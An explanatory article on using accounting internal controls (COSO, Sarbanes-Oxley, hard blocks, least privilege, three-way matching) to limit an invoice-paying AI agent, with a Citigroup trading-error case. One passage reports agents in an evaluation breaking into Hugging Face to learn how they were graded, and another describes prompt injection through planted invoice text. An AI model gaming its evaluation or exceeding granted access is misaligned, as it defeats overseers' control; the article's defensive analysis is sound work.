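# Preventive, detective and corrective internal controls as a model for limiting AI agents

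## What are internal controls, and why are they proposed as a model for AI agents?

Internal controls are the rules, checks and reviews an organization uses to keep its money, records and operations in order. Examples include letting a clerk enter invoices but not pay them, requiring a password for the payroll software, and comparing the ledger with the bank statement each month. Accounting bodies and some AI researchers now propose the same methods for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems, for instance by paying invoices or changing files. The methods are appealing because companies have long had to give money and authority to people they could not fully trust or constantly watch, and have learned a good deal about limiting the damage.

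### The COSO framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The usual definition of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative, dating from 1985, of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO published its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992 and updated it in 2013. The framework defines internal control as a process that an organization's board, managers and other staff carry out, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. The process is meant to provide reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the organization will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. Under this definition, people run the controls, from the board downwards. The definition doesn't specify what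 the controls apply to, and companies have long applied them to software as well as to staff.

The framework has five components. The control environment consists of the standards, structures and example set by leaders that show staff how seriously to take controls. Risk assessment means working out what could keep the organization from meeting its objectives, and how badly. Control activities are the actions that reduce those risks, such as approvals, verifications and reconciliations. Information and communication means getting reliable information to everyone who needs it to do their part. Monitoring activities check whether all five components are in place and working. COSO also sets out 17 principles under these components, such as enforcing accountability (principle 5) and assessing the risk of fraud (principle 8).

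US law requires public companies to do much of this. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires them to keep internal accounting controls so that staff carry out transactions only as management has authorized, and so that someone compares recorded assets with actual ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made executives publicly accountable for such controls. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report, accept responsibility for the controls behind it and disclose significant changes in them. Section 404(a) requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Under section 404(b), as the Center for Audit Quality summarizes it, most large public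 companies must also have their independent auditor report on those controls; Congress exempted smaller companies and some newly listed ones because of the cost. These duties still apply when an AI agent makes a company's payments, because the payments end up in accounts that the two executives must certify.

### Three kinds of control on one invoice

A preventive control should stop an error or an unauthorized act before it takes effect. A detective control finds one that has already happened. A corrective control repairs the damage after detection and removes its cause. The Center for Audit Quality names only the preventive and detective categories and treats correction as the reason for detection. Keeping correction separate is useful because a company can be good at finding errors but bad at undoing them.

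Suppose a supplier delivers forty office chairs and sends an invoice for $2,000. Two preventive controls apply before anyone pays. The accounting software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and blocks the payment if they disagree. The clerk who entered the invoice has no authority to release the money, so a colleague releases it.

Suppose the supplier then sends the invoice again under a slightly different number, and the software checks whether a delivery receipt exists but not whether an earlier invoice has already used it. The colleague sees a matching receipt and releases a second $2,000. At the end of the month, an accountant compares the supplier's statement with the company's ledger and asks why there are two payments for one delivery. That comparison is a detective control, and it may come four weeks after the payment. In the corrective stage, the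 company recovers the $2,000 or deducts it from the next bill, and corrects the ledger. It also changes the matching rule so that each receipt supports only one invoice, because otherwise the next duplicate would be paid too.

The sections that follow use the example of an AI agent that does both the clerk's job and the colleague's. An imaginary company, the deployer, gives the agent its task, access and authority. The agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each, for a total of $20 million. Its authorization limit, the largest transaction it may carry out without further approval, is $10,000, and any larger payment goes to a person. This limit caps the loss from any one payment at five times the average invoice, but it does not limit the number of wrong payments. A hundred average-sized payments sent to the wrong account would cost $200,000, even though each is well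 below the limit.

### Limiting power instead of capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for limiting an agent from outside in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish an AI system's capability, roughly what it is able to do, from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They see the danger as a causal chain in which growing capability leads to growing power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they want to intervene between capability and power. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that this link will not break, and they focus on alignment, which means changing the AI system itself so that it acts as its developers and users intend.

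The payment agent illustrates the difference between capability and power. Its capability is whatever the underlying model can do, which may include writing software or a persuasive letter to the bank. Its power is its access to the payment system, which is limited to $10,000 at a time. If the deployer switches to a much better model, the agent's capability increases but its power stays the same, provided that the payment system enforces the limit and the agent cannot change it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the general point that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it, so that the system cannot escape them by improving its own design.

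Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor list come from safety engineering and computer security. These include least privilege (giving each actor only the access its task needs), circuit breakers that halt operations when some measure crosses a safety threshold, auditing, monitoring, and designs that keep actions reversible. An accountant would know nearly all of these by other names. Least privilege is an access restriction, and an audit is a detective control. Narayanan and Kapoor also name financial controls among the existing institutional safeguards that they count as layers of protection against catastrophic misalignment. However, they mention them only briefly and don't say how an approval limit or a reconciliation would perform when applied to an AI agent.

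The argument holds only as long as capability does not turn into power by itself. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that controlling AI without first aligning it did not look particularly hard. During an evaluation in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The agents had used their capability to gain access that went beyond their task. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that extra investment in control will probably do more good than extra investment in alignment. They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they no longer consider the control of agents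 a solved problem. They ask for research, usable tools and standards of organizational governance.

That concession arguably strengthens the case for looking at internal control. If the precautions were known and the company did not take them, the failure was partly organizational, and the COSO framework is meant to get organizations to take known precautions. The concession gives less support to the claim that external limits will hold against more capable agents, because the judgement that known methods would have stopped one break-in was made afterwards and concerns agents that already exist.

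### COSO's guidance of February 2026

The accountants' proposal is more detailed. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five components and the 17 principles and explains what each requires for generative AI. COSO commissioned the guidance from three accounting professors and two practitioners, one at the accounting firm EY and one at Meta. The guidance covers agents because its definition of generative AI includes models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with external tools. COSO's chair, Lucia Wind, defended using the old framework by saying that it gives organizations a clear and proven structure, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*. AI is entering financial reporting faster than the governance frameworks meant to protect it have evolved,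 according to *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* (2026) in FEI Daily, which is published by one of COSO's sponsoring associations.

COSO had already done something similar for robotic process automation, in which bots imitate a person's clicks and follow fixed rules. Emett and colleagues explain why generative AI needs new guidance. Its outputs are probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so they say an organization should treat them as claims to validate and never accept them as fact by default. Models, prompts and source data change often, sometimes through a vendor update that nobody at the deploying organization notices. Automation can multiply errors as well as good work, and almost anyone can start using the tools without asking. A more helpful difference is that one AI model can check the output of another. They also advise asking whether a job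 needs generative AI at all, since ordinary rule-based automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky.

The guidance sorts uses of AI into eight capability types based on what the system does, because product names change too fast. The payment agent falls under at least three of these types, since it extracts data from invoices, processes transactions, and carries out several steps in sequence with little human input. For each type, Emett and colleagues give typical risks, controls under each of the five components, performance measures, and the documents that would show an auditor that the controls exist. The controls for automated transaction processing include a tested confidence threshold below which the system may not post an entry by itself, a queue where people review exceptions, settings that no one can change alone, and reconciliations that someone periodically repeats by hand.

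Emett and colleagues describe a six-step cycle in which an organization sets up a governance structure, makes an inventory of its uses of generative AI, assesses the risks, designs controls, introduces them, and monitors the results before starting again. In step 4, the organization should design preventive, detective and corrective controls for every significant risk and decide how to measure whether they work. For an AI that reads invoices, they suggest confidence thresholds, human review whenever an invoice arrives in a new format, a monthly sample to test accuracy, and agreed deadlines for clearing the exceptions queue. They do not label these controls as preventive, detective or corrective, but thresholds and review act before anyone relies on the data, and the monthly sample can only find errors afterwards. The deadlines make people deal with doubtful items promptly, but nothing in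 the example recovers money already paid to the wrong supplier.

One of their illustrative cases shows correction more fully. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and the monthly expense disappeared from the books. The month-end comparison of actual with expected figures revealed the gap, but the close took longer and the team had to make an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had a controller review the model's logic at each close. Nobody lost money because the error was an entry in the books, whereas a wrong payment by an agent would be harder to correct.

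The guidance is limited as evidence because it offers considered advice from experts and short illustrations, but no trial that compares agents under these controls with agents without them. Wind's word "proven" rests on experience with people and conventional software, and even that evidence needs careful interpretation. The Center for Audit Quality cites a 2009 analysis of companies that had all declared their controls over financial reporting effective. Those without an outside audit of the controls later restated their accounts at a rate 46 percent higher than those with one. This supports checking controls, but the law exempts mainly smaller companies from the audit, and these may have weaker controls to begin with, for instance because they have too few staff to divide duties properly.

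### Slow, identifiable and punishable

The main objection to applying these controls to AI agents is that they developed around people and rule-following software, and an AI agent is neither. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) calls it a category error when risk managers treat AI as close enough to a model, a piece of software or an outside service to fit a framework made for one of those. EY says such frameworks assume stable inputs, predictable behaviour and transparent logic. EY sells advice on this problem, so it has an interest in presenting it as large, but Emett and colleagues also concede that generative AI is probabilistic, changeable and opaque. A script that has paid a thousand invoices correctly will pay the next identical one correctly too, whereas an agent is only likely to.

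The assumptions about people are less visible because nobody had reason to write them down. One is that people work slowly. A clerk who starts sending money to the wrong account gets through a limited number of invoices before somebody notices, so a monthly reconciliation may be soon enough. The payment agent handles about 500 invoices on an average working day, and unless something limits its speed, it could pay them all within minutes.

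People are also identifiable. When a payment goes wrong, the log shows whose password released it, and the person behind that login is the same from month to month. With an agent, the vendor may have recently replaced the model behind the login, or several copies may be using it at once. Emett and colleagues therefore call for a named human owner for every tool, and for logs that record the prompt, the output and the model version. These measures make the history traceable, but they may not give the deployer somebody to hold to account in the way that a signature does.

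Detective controls work in large part because people can lose their jobs or go to prison, so an employee who expects an audit has a reason to behave before it takes place. The accountability principle in COSO's framework depends on people caring about such consequences, and the 2026 guidance accordingly applies them to those who misuse AI or fail to oversee it. The risk to an agent's deployer may be enough to get better controls built, but it will not by itself make the agent hesitate, since the agent has no salary to lose.

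Supporters of the transfer can fairly answer that COSO's components prescribe no particular technology and have already outlasted several generations of it. An organization still needs to know its risks, act on them and check that its actions work, whether people or AI agents pay its invoices. But particular controls can stop working even if the framework still applies. The Center for Audit Quality justifies dividing duties between two employees partly by the lower chance that two people will make the same error, and that may not hold for two copies of a model. The objection therefore needs testing control by control. The following sections examine each of these assumptions, starting with which controls can stop a payment.

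## Which controls stop an action, and which only find it afterwards?

Accountants sort controls into preventive and detective, but a control labelled preventive may be unable to stop a payment. *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, defines preventive controls by their objective of preventing errors or fraud that could misstate the accounts. A control can therefore count as preventive even if it never achieves that objective. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) revised for federal agencies in May 2025, classifies controls by timing instead, and its first example of a preventive control is training. A clerk who has taken a fraud course is probably less likely to pay a false invoice, but the course cannot stop the payment if the clerk tries to make it anyway.

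GAO acknowledges that an organization can often use the same activity as either a preventive or a detective control, depending on when and how it does so. Data matching, for example, is on both of GAO's lists. An agency can compare applicants with a government database before it pays them, or run the same comparison on people it has already paid. Only the earlier comparison can stop a payment, and only if a mismatch puts the payment on hold.

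### Four questions to ask of a control

It is more useful to sort controls by how they work:

- Does the control act before the effect? For the payment agent, the effect is money leaving the company's bank account. If the bank sends the day's payments at six o'clock, a check at five is still in time.
- Can the actor complete the action without the control? A clerk may have orders to email a manager before paying. If the software pays whether or not the email exists, the clerk can do without it.
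- Can the actor change or override it? This includes raising a limit, switching off a check and clicking a warning away.
- Does it depend on someone noticing and responding? An alert in an unread mailbox has no effect.

A hard block stops an action before it happens. The actor cannot avoid or override it, and it works without anyone having to notice anything. A soft warning also appears before the action, but the actor can dismiss it, so it works only if the actor reads and follows it.

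The table below applies the questions to eight common controls, with the payment agent as the actor. It lists each control in two versions, one that blocks the action and one that is only a rule, which people or the agent might not follow.

| Control | Version | Acts before the money leaves? | Can the agent pay without it? | Can the agent change or override it? | Depends on someone noticing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
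| Authorization limit | Blocks: the payment system rejects any payment above $10,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Authorization limit | Rule only: the policy manual gives a limit of $10,000 | If followed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access restriction | Blocks: the agent's login cannot edit suppliers' bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access restriction | Rule only: the agent has orders not to edit them | If followed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
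| Approval | Blocks: the payment stays on hold until a person releases it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approval | Rule only: the agent should ask a manager first | If followed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Segregated duties | Blocks: the system refuses a release from the login that entered the invoice | Yes | No | Only with a second login | Yes |
| Segregated duties | Rule only: job descriptions divide the tasks, but one login can do both | If followed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
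| Exception report | Blocks: the software holds each unusual payment until someone clears it | Yes | Only if the software does not flag it | No | Yes |
| Exception report | Rule only: someone should read a list of unusual payments the next day | No | Yes | Yes, if it writes the list | Yes |
| Reconciliation | Blocks: the payment run waits until its total equals that of the approved invoices | Yes | No | No | Only if the totals differ |
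| Reconciliation | Rule only: an accountant should compare the ledger with the bank statement each month | No | Yes | Not the bank's figures | Yes |
| Management review | Blocks: tomorrow's payments wait until a manager has checked today's | Only for tomorrow's payments | Today's, yes | No | Yes |
| Management review | Rule only: managers should read a monthly spending summary | No | Yes | Yes, if it writes the summary | Yes |
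| Audit | Blocks: an auditor checks selected payments before release | Yes | Only those not selected | No | Yes |
| Audit | Rule only: the audit plan calls for a yearly sample | No | Yes | Only by altering records | Yes |

When a control is only a rule, the agent can pay without following it. Among the versions that block payment, a limit or a missing access right works without anyone's attention, but an approval guarantees only that the payment waits. If the approver releases everything in the queue, wrong payments are delayed but not stopped. Approval therefore depends on how carefully approvers check the payments, as does the division of duties.

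Exception reports, reconciliations, reviews and audits can block a payment only if the company holds the payment until they are done. Most companies run them afterwards, because suppliers expect their money on time. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, since these generally use resources most efficiently and work well against fraud and improper payments. Where prevention isn't possible, it advises stronger and faster detective controls. Putting prevention first makes sense for controls that block an action, but an organization that responds by adding paragraphs to its manual hasn't done so.

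Even a hard block does not stop everyone. The PCAOB warns that employees can get around internal controls by colluding, and that managers can override them. Somebody in the company can change the $10,000 limit, so it would no longer block an agent working under that person's login.

### Citigroup's basket trade of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, later fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe in detail what happened instead of the intended sale.

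The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58 million, which seemed right.

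At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which cancelled any order for a single share that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The rest were soft warnings. The trader could either override these or cancel the whole basket, and overrode them without scrolling down. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, was for baskets worth more than $100 million. It appeared, but it contained no figure because the software could not calculate the total without the data feed. A final box correctly gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion and asked for confirmation, and the trader clicked OK.

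The orders passed to a second system, which cuts large orders into small ones and sells them over the day. That system had controls of its own, and the FCA follows the basket through both systems:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
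| The trading system began to sell, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained available for sale until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges had executed by then | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The staff assigned to watch the orders did not stop the sale. The team that usually did this was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on any of 284 alerts about oversized orders. That desk was handling clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause. A second monitoring team had software that filtered out nearly all the alerts, and at 09:31 it sent its email about the few that remained.

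By that time the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. It showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly, when it should have shown a long position, which gains if prices rise, of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Meanwhile, a major index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

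The hard blocks on order entry stopped more than half of the basket by value. Because each block applied to one share order at a time, the rest got through, and it was still over 3,000 times the size of the intended trade. Both regulators call a hard limit on the value of the whole basket the primary preventive control for this kind of mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the trade. The new limit was $4 billion, so it would almost certainly have stopped the $444 billion basket. But it is also about 69 times the intended trade, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion would still get through if no single order in it was too large.

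GAO says that a control applied at a more detailed level is generally more precise. That is reasonable for finding one wrong item, but Citigroup had detailed limits and none on the total, and the payment agent has the same gap. If it paid $9,900 on each of a day's 500 invoices, it would spend almost $5 million instead of the usual $1 million without ever reaching its per-invoice limit. A second hard block on the daily total, at perhaps $1.5 million, would cap a day's loss at that amount but would also delay some genuine invoices on a busy day.

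An agent could read all 711 warnings in seconds, which removes one cause of the trader's mistake. But the final box was short and showed the correct figure, and the trader still accepted it, believing the order was right. An agent that misreads an invoice may dismiss a warning because of the same misreading. A deployer should therefore not count a warning the agent can dismiss as a limit on the agent.

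### Where to put an agent's limit

The deployer can put the $10,000 limit in several places. The easiest is the prompt, the written instructions that the agent receives with its task. A sentence there that forbids larger payments is equivalent to a line in the policy manual. A good agent will probably follow it nearly always, but the sentence cannot stop a payment when the agent does not follow it. The agent may also mistake other text for instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in something that the agent will read, such as an invoice. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this as more dangerous when the purpose of the automation is to process outside documents at scale. An agent that pays invoices does this kind of work.

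A permission request can be a rule the agent is told to follow or a block that software enforces, depending on what triggers it. If the prompt tells the agent to ask a person before any large payment, the agent can fail to ask, but if the payment software holds every payment above $10,000 until a person answers, the agent can't skip the approval. The person may see the same message in both cases, so the deployer has to check which design it has.

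A credential is the login or key that identifies the agent to other software. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to release more than $10,000, the payment system will reject a larger payment, whatever the agent has concluded about it. A cap enforced by the bank is stronger because it still works if the agent, or an intruder using the agent's access, takes control of the company's own payment system. But the bank's cap won't stop an agent that can reach a login that raises the cap on the bank's website.

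In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) recommend enforcement of this kind as part of a method for deciding what an organization needs before it deploys an agent. They distinguish a policy that restricts access from the authorization system that enforces it whenever the agent requests data or uses a tool. They also discuss guardrails, which inspect an agent's inputs and outputs and block or escalate anything that breaks a policy. Because a guardrail may fail to recognize a forbidden action, they advise that, where feasible, something independent of the agent's interpretation should also enforce the most important prohibitions. They illustrate the method with a fictional bank and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it improves deployment decisions. Still, the advice is consistent with what happened at Citigroup, where the hard blocks worked even though the trader had misunderstood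 the order.

The deployer also has to decide what happens when a control lacks the data it needs. Cuneo and colleagues ask for every control's specification to include this "failure behavior". Citigroup's basket-total warning let the order continue when the price feed was down. Similarly, if currency conversion failed, the payment system could pay a foreign invoice without comparing the amount with the limit. It is safer to hold any payment whose dollar value the system can't calculate.

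### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

A limit on amounts does little good if the agent can do harm in other ways. An agent that can edit suppliers' bank details, for example, can send $2,000 to the wrong account and stay well below its limit. Least privilege deals with this by removing every right the task does not need. GAO asks agencies to restrict users to the functions that match their responsibilities, with separate rights to create, read, edit or delete a file. The payment agent needs to read invoices, orders and delivery receipts, and to submit payments to suppliers that someone else has already approved. It does not need to add a supplier, change an account number, raise its own limit or delete log entries.

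Companies often give an agent more access than its task needs because it is easier. Guda and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, describe a system of agents that they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The institution's access-management software had no procedure for limiting a credential to an agent's narrow task, so by default the agents used service accounts, which are logins for software, with permissions far beyond what any one task required. Access reviews later found permissions that no job role justified, because the system was designed as if every user were an employee with a job description. Guda and colleagues consider this a control failure whether or not anyone attacks the agents. This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, and they don't say how many accounts were involved. But many companies assign access by job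 role, and agents fit badly into any such scheme.

Controls should also limit how long access lasts. GAO wants access rights to change promptly when employees move to another job or leave. An agent may finish its task without any such event to remind the administrator to revoke its access, so its login can remain valid for months. A short-lived credential solves this by expiring after minutes or hours. The payment agent could receive a new one for each day's batch, so a copy stolen on Monday would no longer work on Tuesday.

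Credential expiry helps less against the agent itself. In 15 minutes, an agent can pay a whole day's invoices wrongly. If it can renew the credential without anyone's consent, expiry hardly restricts it. The deployer still needs the narrow rights and the daily cap.

### What a hard block cannot judge

A hard block checks something software can read, such as an amount, an account number or a login, against a fixed condition. The purpose of a payment is rarely available in a form it can check. Suppose a manager has an approved supplier repaint the manager's house and bill the company $6,000 for office repairs. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit. Matching the invoice to an order and a receipt does not expose the fraud if the manager placed the order and confirms that the work is done. The agent makes the payment even though every block works as designed.

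Some misuse leaves a pattern that software can recognize. An $18,000 invoice paid as two amounts of $9,000 gets past the limit on single payments, but a weekly limit per supplier would catch it. The weekly limit would also block legitimate payments to a supplier who had delivered twice in a week, and it would miss a fraud that used two suppliers. GAO notes that fraud is hard to detect because the people who commit it try to conceal it. Anyone who knows the limits, including an agent that has run into them a few times, can keep each payment within them.

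Hard blocks also stop proper payments. A genuine invoice for $12,000 has to wait for a person to approve it, and if this happens every day, staff will want a higher limit. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5 percent from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the firm raised the threshold to 15 percent. The control was still a hard block, but according to the FCA, nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the trade of May 2022, when the 5 percent setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

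The painting invoice would need a different kind of check, in which someone looks at the office walls to see what the company received for its $6,000. This could happen before the payment or a month later. Either way, the company would depend on someone noticing that the walls had no fresh paint.

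## What makes automated controls in accounting systems more reliable than manual ones?

A hard block on payments usually runs inside enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps a company's purchasing, inventory, sales and accounting records in one shared database. The software can therefore compare entries made by the warehouse, the buyers and the accountants. *Anchor* (2026) tests AI agents in Odoo, an open-source ERP package whose purchasing, inventory, manufacturing, sales and invoicing records represent the state of a whole business.

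An application control is a check built into business software. Accountants generally trust application controls more than the same checks done by hand, and auditors test them less. Their reasons also help determine whether an AI agent should get the same trust and lighter testing.

### The three-way match

For the payment agent, the most important application control is the three-way match, which compares three documents. The purchase order records what the company agreed to buy, in what quantity and at what price. The goods receipt records what arrived, and warehouse staff enter it after counting the delivery. The invoice is the supplier's request for payment. A typical match has five steps:

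1. The software looks up the purchase order whose number appears on the invoice.
2. It compares the quantity billed with the quantity received, leaving out anything that an earlier invoice already covers.
3. It compares the price billed with the price on the order.
4. It compares any difference with the tolerance, the largest difference the company accepts without asking a person.
5. If every difference is within tolerance, the invoice joins the next payment run. If not, the software sets a payment block, and the invoice stays out of every run until the documents agree or an authorized person releases it.

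Suppose the company tolerates a 2 percent difference in price and none in quantity. It orders forty office chairs at $50 each, and all forty arrive. The supplier bills for forty chairs at $50.50 each. The quantities match and the price is only 1 percent too high, so the software pays the full $2,020.

A month later the company orders 40 more chairs, but only 36 arrive. The supplier bills for all 40 at the correct price of $50 each, and the software blocks the whole $2,000 payment because the invoice includes four chairs the warehouse never received. A buyer calls the supplier. If the missing chairs turn up, the warehouse enters a second receipt and the documents match. Otherwise the supplier can issue a $200 credit. But a manager who is tired of the supplier's phone calls might release the block, and the company would then pay for chairs it doesn't have.

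A clerk with three sheets of paper can make the same comparison, and on a single invoice may do it better, for instance by noticing that the supplier delivered a cheaper model of chair. But the clerk has to do it thousands of times, and on a busy afternoon may compare only the totals or trust a supplier who has always been reliable. The software makes the same comparison on every invoice. It also repeats its mistakes on every invoice, which is bad for the company but makes them easier to find in testing, because a wrong rule gives a wrong result the first time a tester tries a relevant case.

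### Why auditors can test a match once

An auditor who wants to rely on the clerk has to check a sample of invoices from the whole year, because good work in March is weak evidence of good work in October. To test the software, the auditor can try one invoice of each kind: one that matches, one with too high a price, and one with too large a quantity. If the software handles all three correctly, testing a hundred more of the same kinds would add little evidence.

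The auditor can also use the result as a baseline in later years, which the PCAOB's standard AS 2201 calls benchmarking. The standard allows this because entirely automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure. An auditor who tested the match last year may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, provided the auditor verifies that the match has not changed since then. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

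IT general controls determine who can log in to the software and with which rights, who can change it, and who has to approve and test a change before it goes live. They don't check individual invoices, but without them, last year's test of an automated control is evidence only about last year's program. Benchmarking, which relies on such earlier tests, therefore shifts audit work from individual controls to the IT general controls. A failure in the general controls is more serious because it casts doubt on every application control in the same software.

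Some controls suit this treatment better than others. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether they can trace the control to a defined program, how often the application changes, and whether a reliable report shows when the programs in use were last compiled. Purchased software is a good candidate if the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. Even then, the auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time, partly because the business around an unchanged program may change. In the standard's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts stops being effective once staff begin to post credits.

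### Where automated controls fail

An automated control may also depend on tables and settings outside its code. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. The tolerance in the three-way match is another such setting. Raising it from 2 to 20 percent doesn't alter the program or its compilation date, so an auditor who looks only at the program will miss the change.

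Even a tolerance that management has approved can be too loose. If every supplier charged 2 percent more than the agreed price, the company would overpay by roughly $400,000 on its $20 million of monthly invoices, and the system would not block any payments. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but suppliers who learn the tolerance have a reason to overcharge up to it. A second limit in dollars helps with large invoices, and a monthly total of accepted differences for each supplier would show which ones always charge just within the limit.

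Administrator accounts are harder to control, because somebody has to be able to change the settings. An administrator could raise the tolerance at noon, let one inflated invoice through and restore the old value at one o'clock. Comparing the settings at the beginning and end of the year would not reveal the change. The company needs a log of changes that the administrator cannot edit, and someone other than the administrator to read it.

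Manual overrides bring human judgement back into the automated control. If the match blocks 5 percent of the agent's 10,000 monthly invoices, staff have to decide on 500 of them, and an auditor should test those decisions like any other manual work. Rent and electricity bills often have no purchase order or goods receipt, so companies usually approve them without the match. An employee who can label an invoice as one of these can therefore bypass it. For similar reasons, the PCAOB expects auditors to look at controls over management override at every company, and notes that these controls may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers carry out more of the controls themselves.

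Changes made outside the approved process are often well meant. A programmer may repair an urgent fault directly in the live system on the last day of the month and plan to do the paperwork later. The repair may be correct, but no second person has tested it, and the auditor can no longer assume that the automated match is the same one that was tested last year.

### Evidence from companies that automated

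In one set of benchmarking figures, the top quarter of companies had automated at least half of their primary controls, while the bottom quarter had automated 11.54 percent or less. Many companies therefore still carry out most of their primary controls by hand.

*Does automation improve financial reporting?* (Ashraf, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether automation helps. US public companies must disclose material changes to their internal controls in their annual and quarterly reports. Ashraf searched these disclosures for terms such as "automation" and "machine learning" to find companies that had automated part of their financial reporting. One of them, Solo Cup, disclosed in 2011 that new software automated its review and approval of vendors, purchase orders and spending. Ashraf then compared how often companies reported a material weakness, a flaw in controls serious enough that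 a material error in the accounts could reasonably get through.

Companies that had automated their controls had 61.80 percent lower odds of a material weakness. For a company with a 10 percent chance of a material weakness, that would correspond to a drop to about 4 percent. The association also appeared when Ashraf looked at changes over time and when he compared automating companies with similar ones that had not automated. The reduction was in the same area of accounting that the company had automated, which makes it less likely that the automating companies were just better run overall. The automating companies also had to correct published accounts less often.

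The same companies later reduced their oversight. Audit fees and the number of audit committee meetings rose in the first years after automation, then fell below what they would otherwise have been. Share prices reacted more strongly to control weaknesses revealed in those later years, from which Ashraf infers that the failures were more serious. Reduced oversight could also explain part of the later decline in reported weaknesses, since companies and auditors can only report what they find. The lower rate of corrected accounts is some evidence against this explanation, although someone has to discover those errors too.

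Earlier research on accounting technology is mixed. According to Ashraf's summary, Masli and colleagues found in 2010 that companies which installed software for Sarbanes-Oxley compliance between 2004 and 2006 had better internal controls and smaller increases in audit fees, while Choudhary and colleagues found in 2023 that complex information technology can harm financial reporting. Both findings could be true, since a rule that compares two numbers is easier to get right than a network of connected systems. None of this research is evidence about agents built on language models. Ashraf's category includes artificial intelligence, but his example companies automated billing records, access alerts and purchase approvals between 2011 and 2017.

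### Where an AI agent belongs

Automated controls such as the match can be tested lightly because they behave consistently. An AI agent also runs on software, but its outputs vary, so this reasoning doesn't cover its checks. Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that the outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Computers round intermediate results in long calculations, so the order of the steps can affect the answer, and that order can change with how a busy server groups requests.

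A company could probably remove most of this variation by running the model on its own machines, but testing one invoice of each kind would still not be enough. When the match blocks one overpriced invoice, the auditor can expect it to block all of them, because the rule compares two numbers and anyone can read it. An agent has no such rule to inspect, and it may refuse one overpriced invoice but accept the next because the supplier added a polite note about a fuel surcharge.

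The condition that the control has not changed since the baseline is also hard to meet. A vendor may retire the agent's model, and Song argues that a forced move to a new one is itself a release that the company has to verify again. Emett and colleagues want companies to put models, prompts and connections to source data under the same access restrictions and change procedures as other IT assets. Auditors would then at least know when the old baseline has expired, but benchmarking saves very little work if that happens every few months.

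An auditor would therefore need to test the agent's judgement in the same way as a clerk's, using a sample from the whole period and a new sample after each change of model. The sample size would depend on the error rate the auditor could accept. Song suggests running each test case three to five times and counting it as a success only if every run succeeds, because even one forbidden payment matters.

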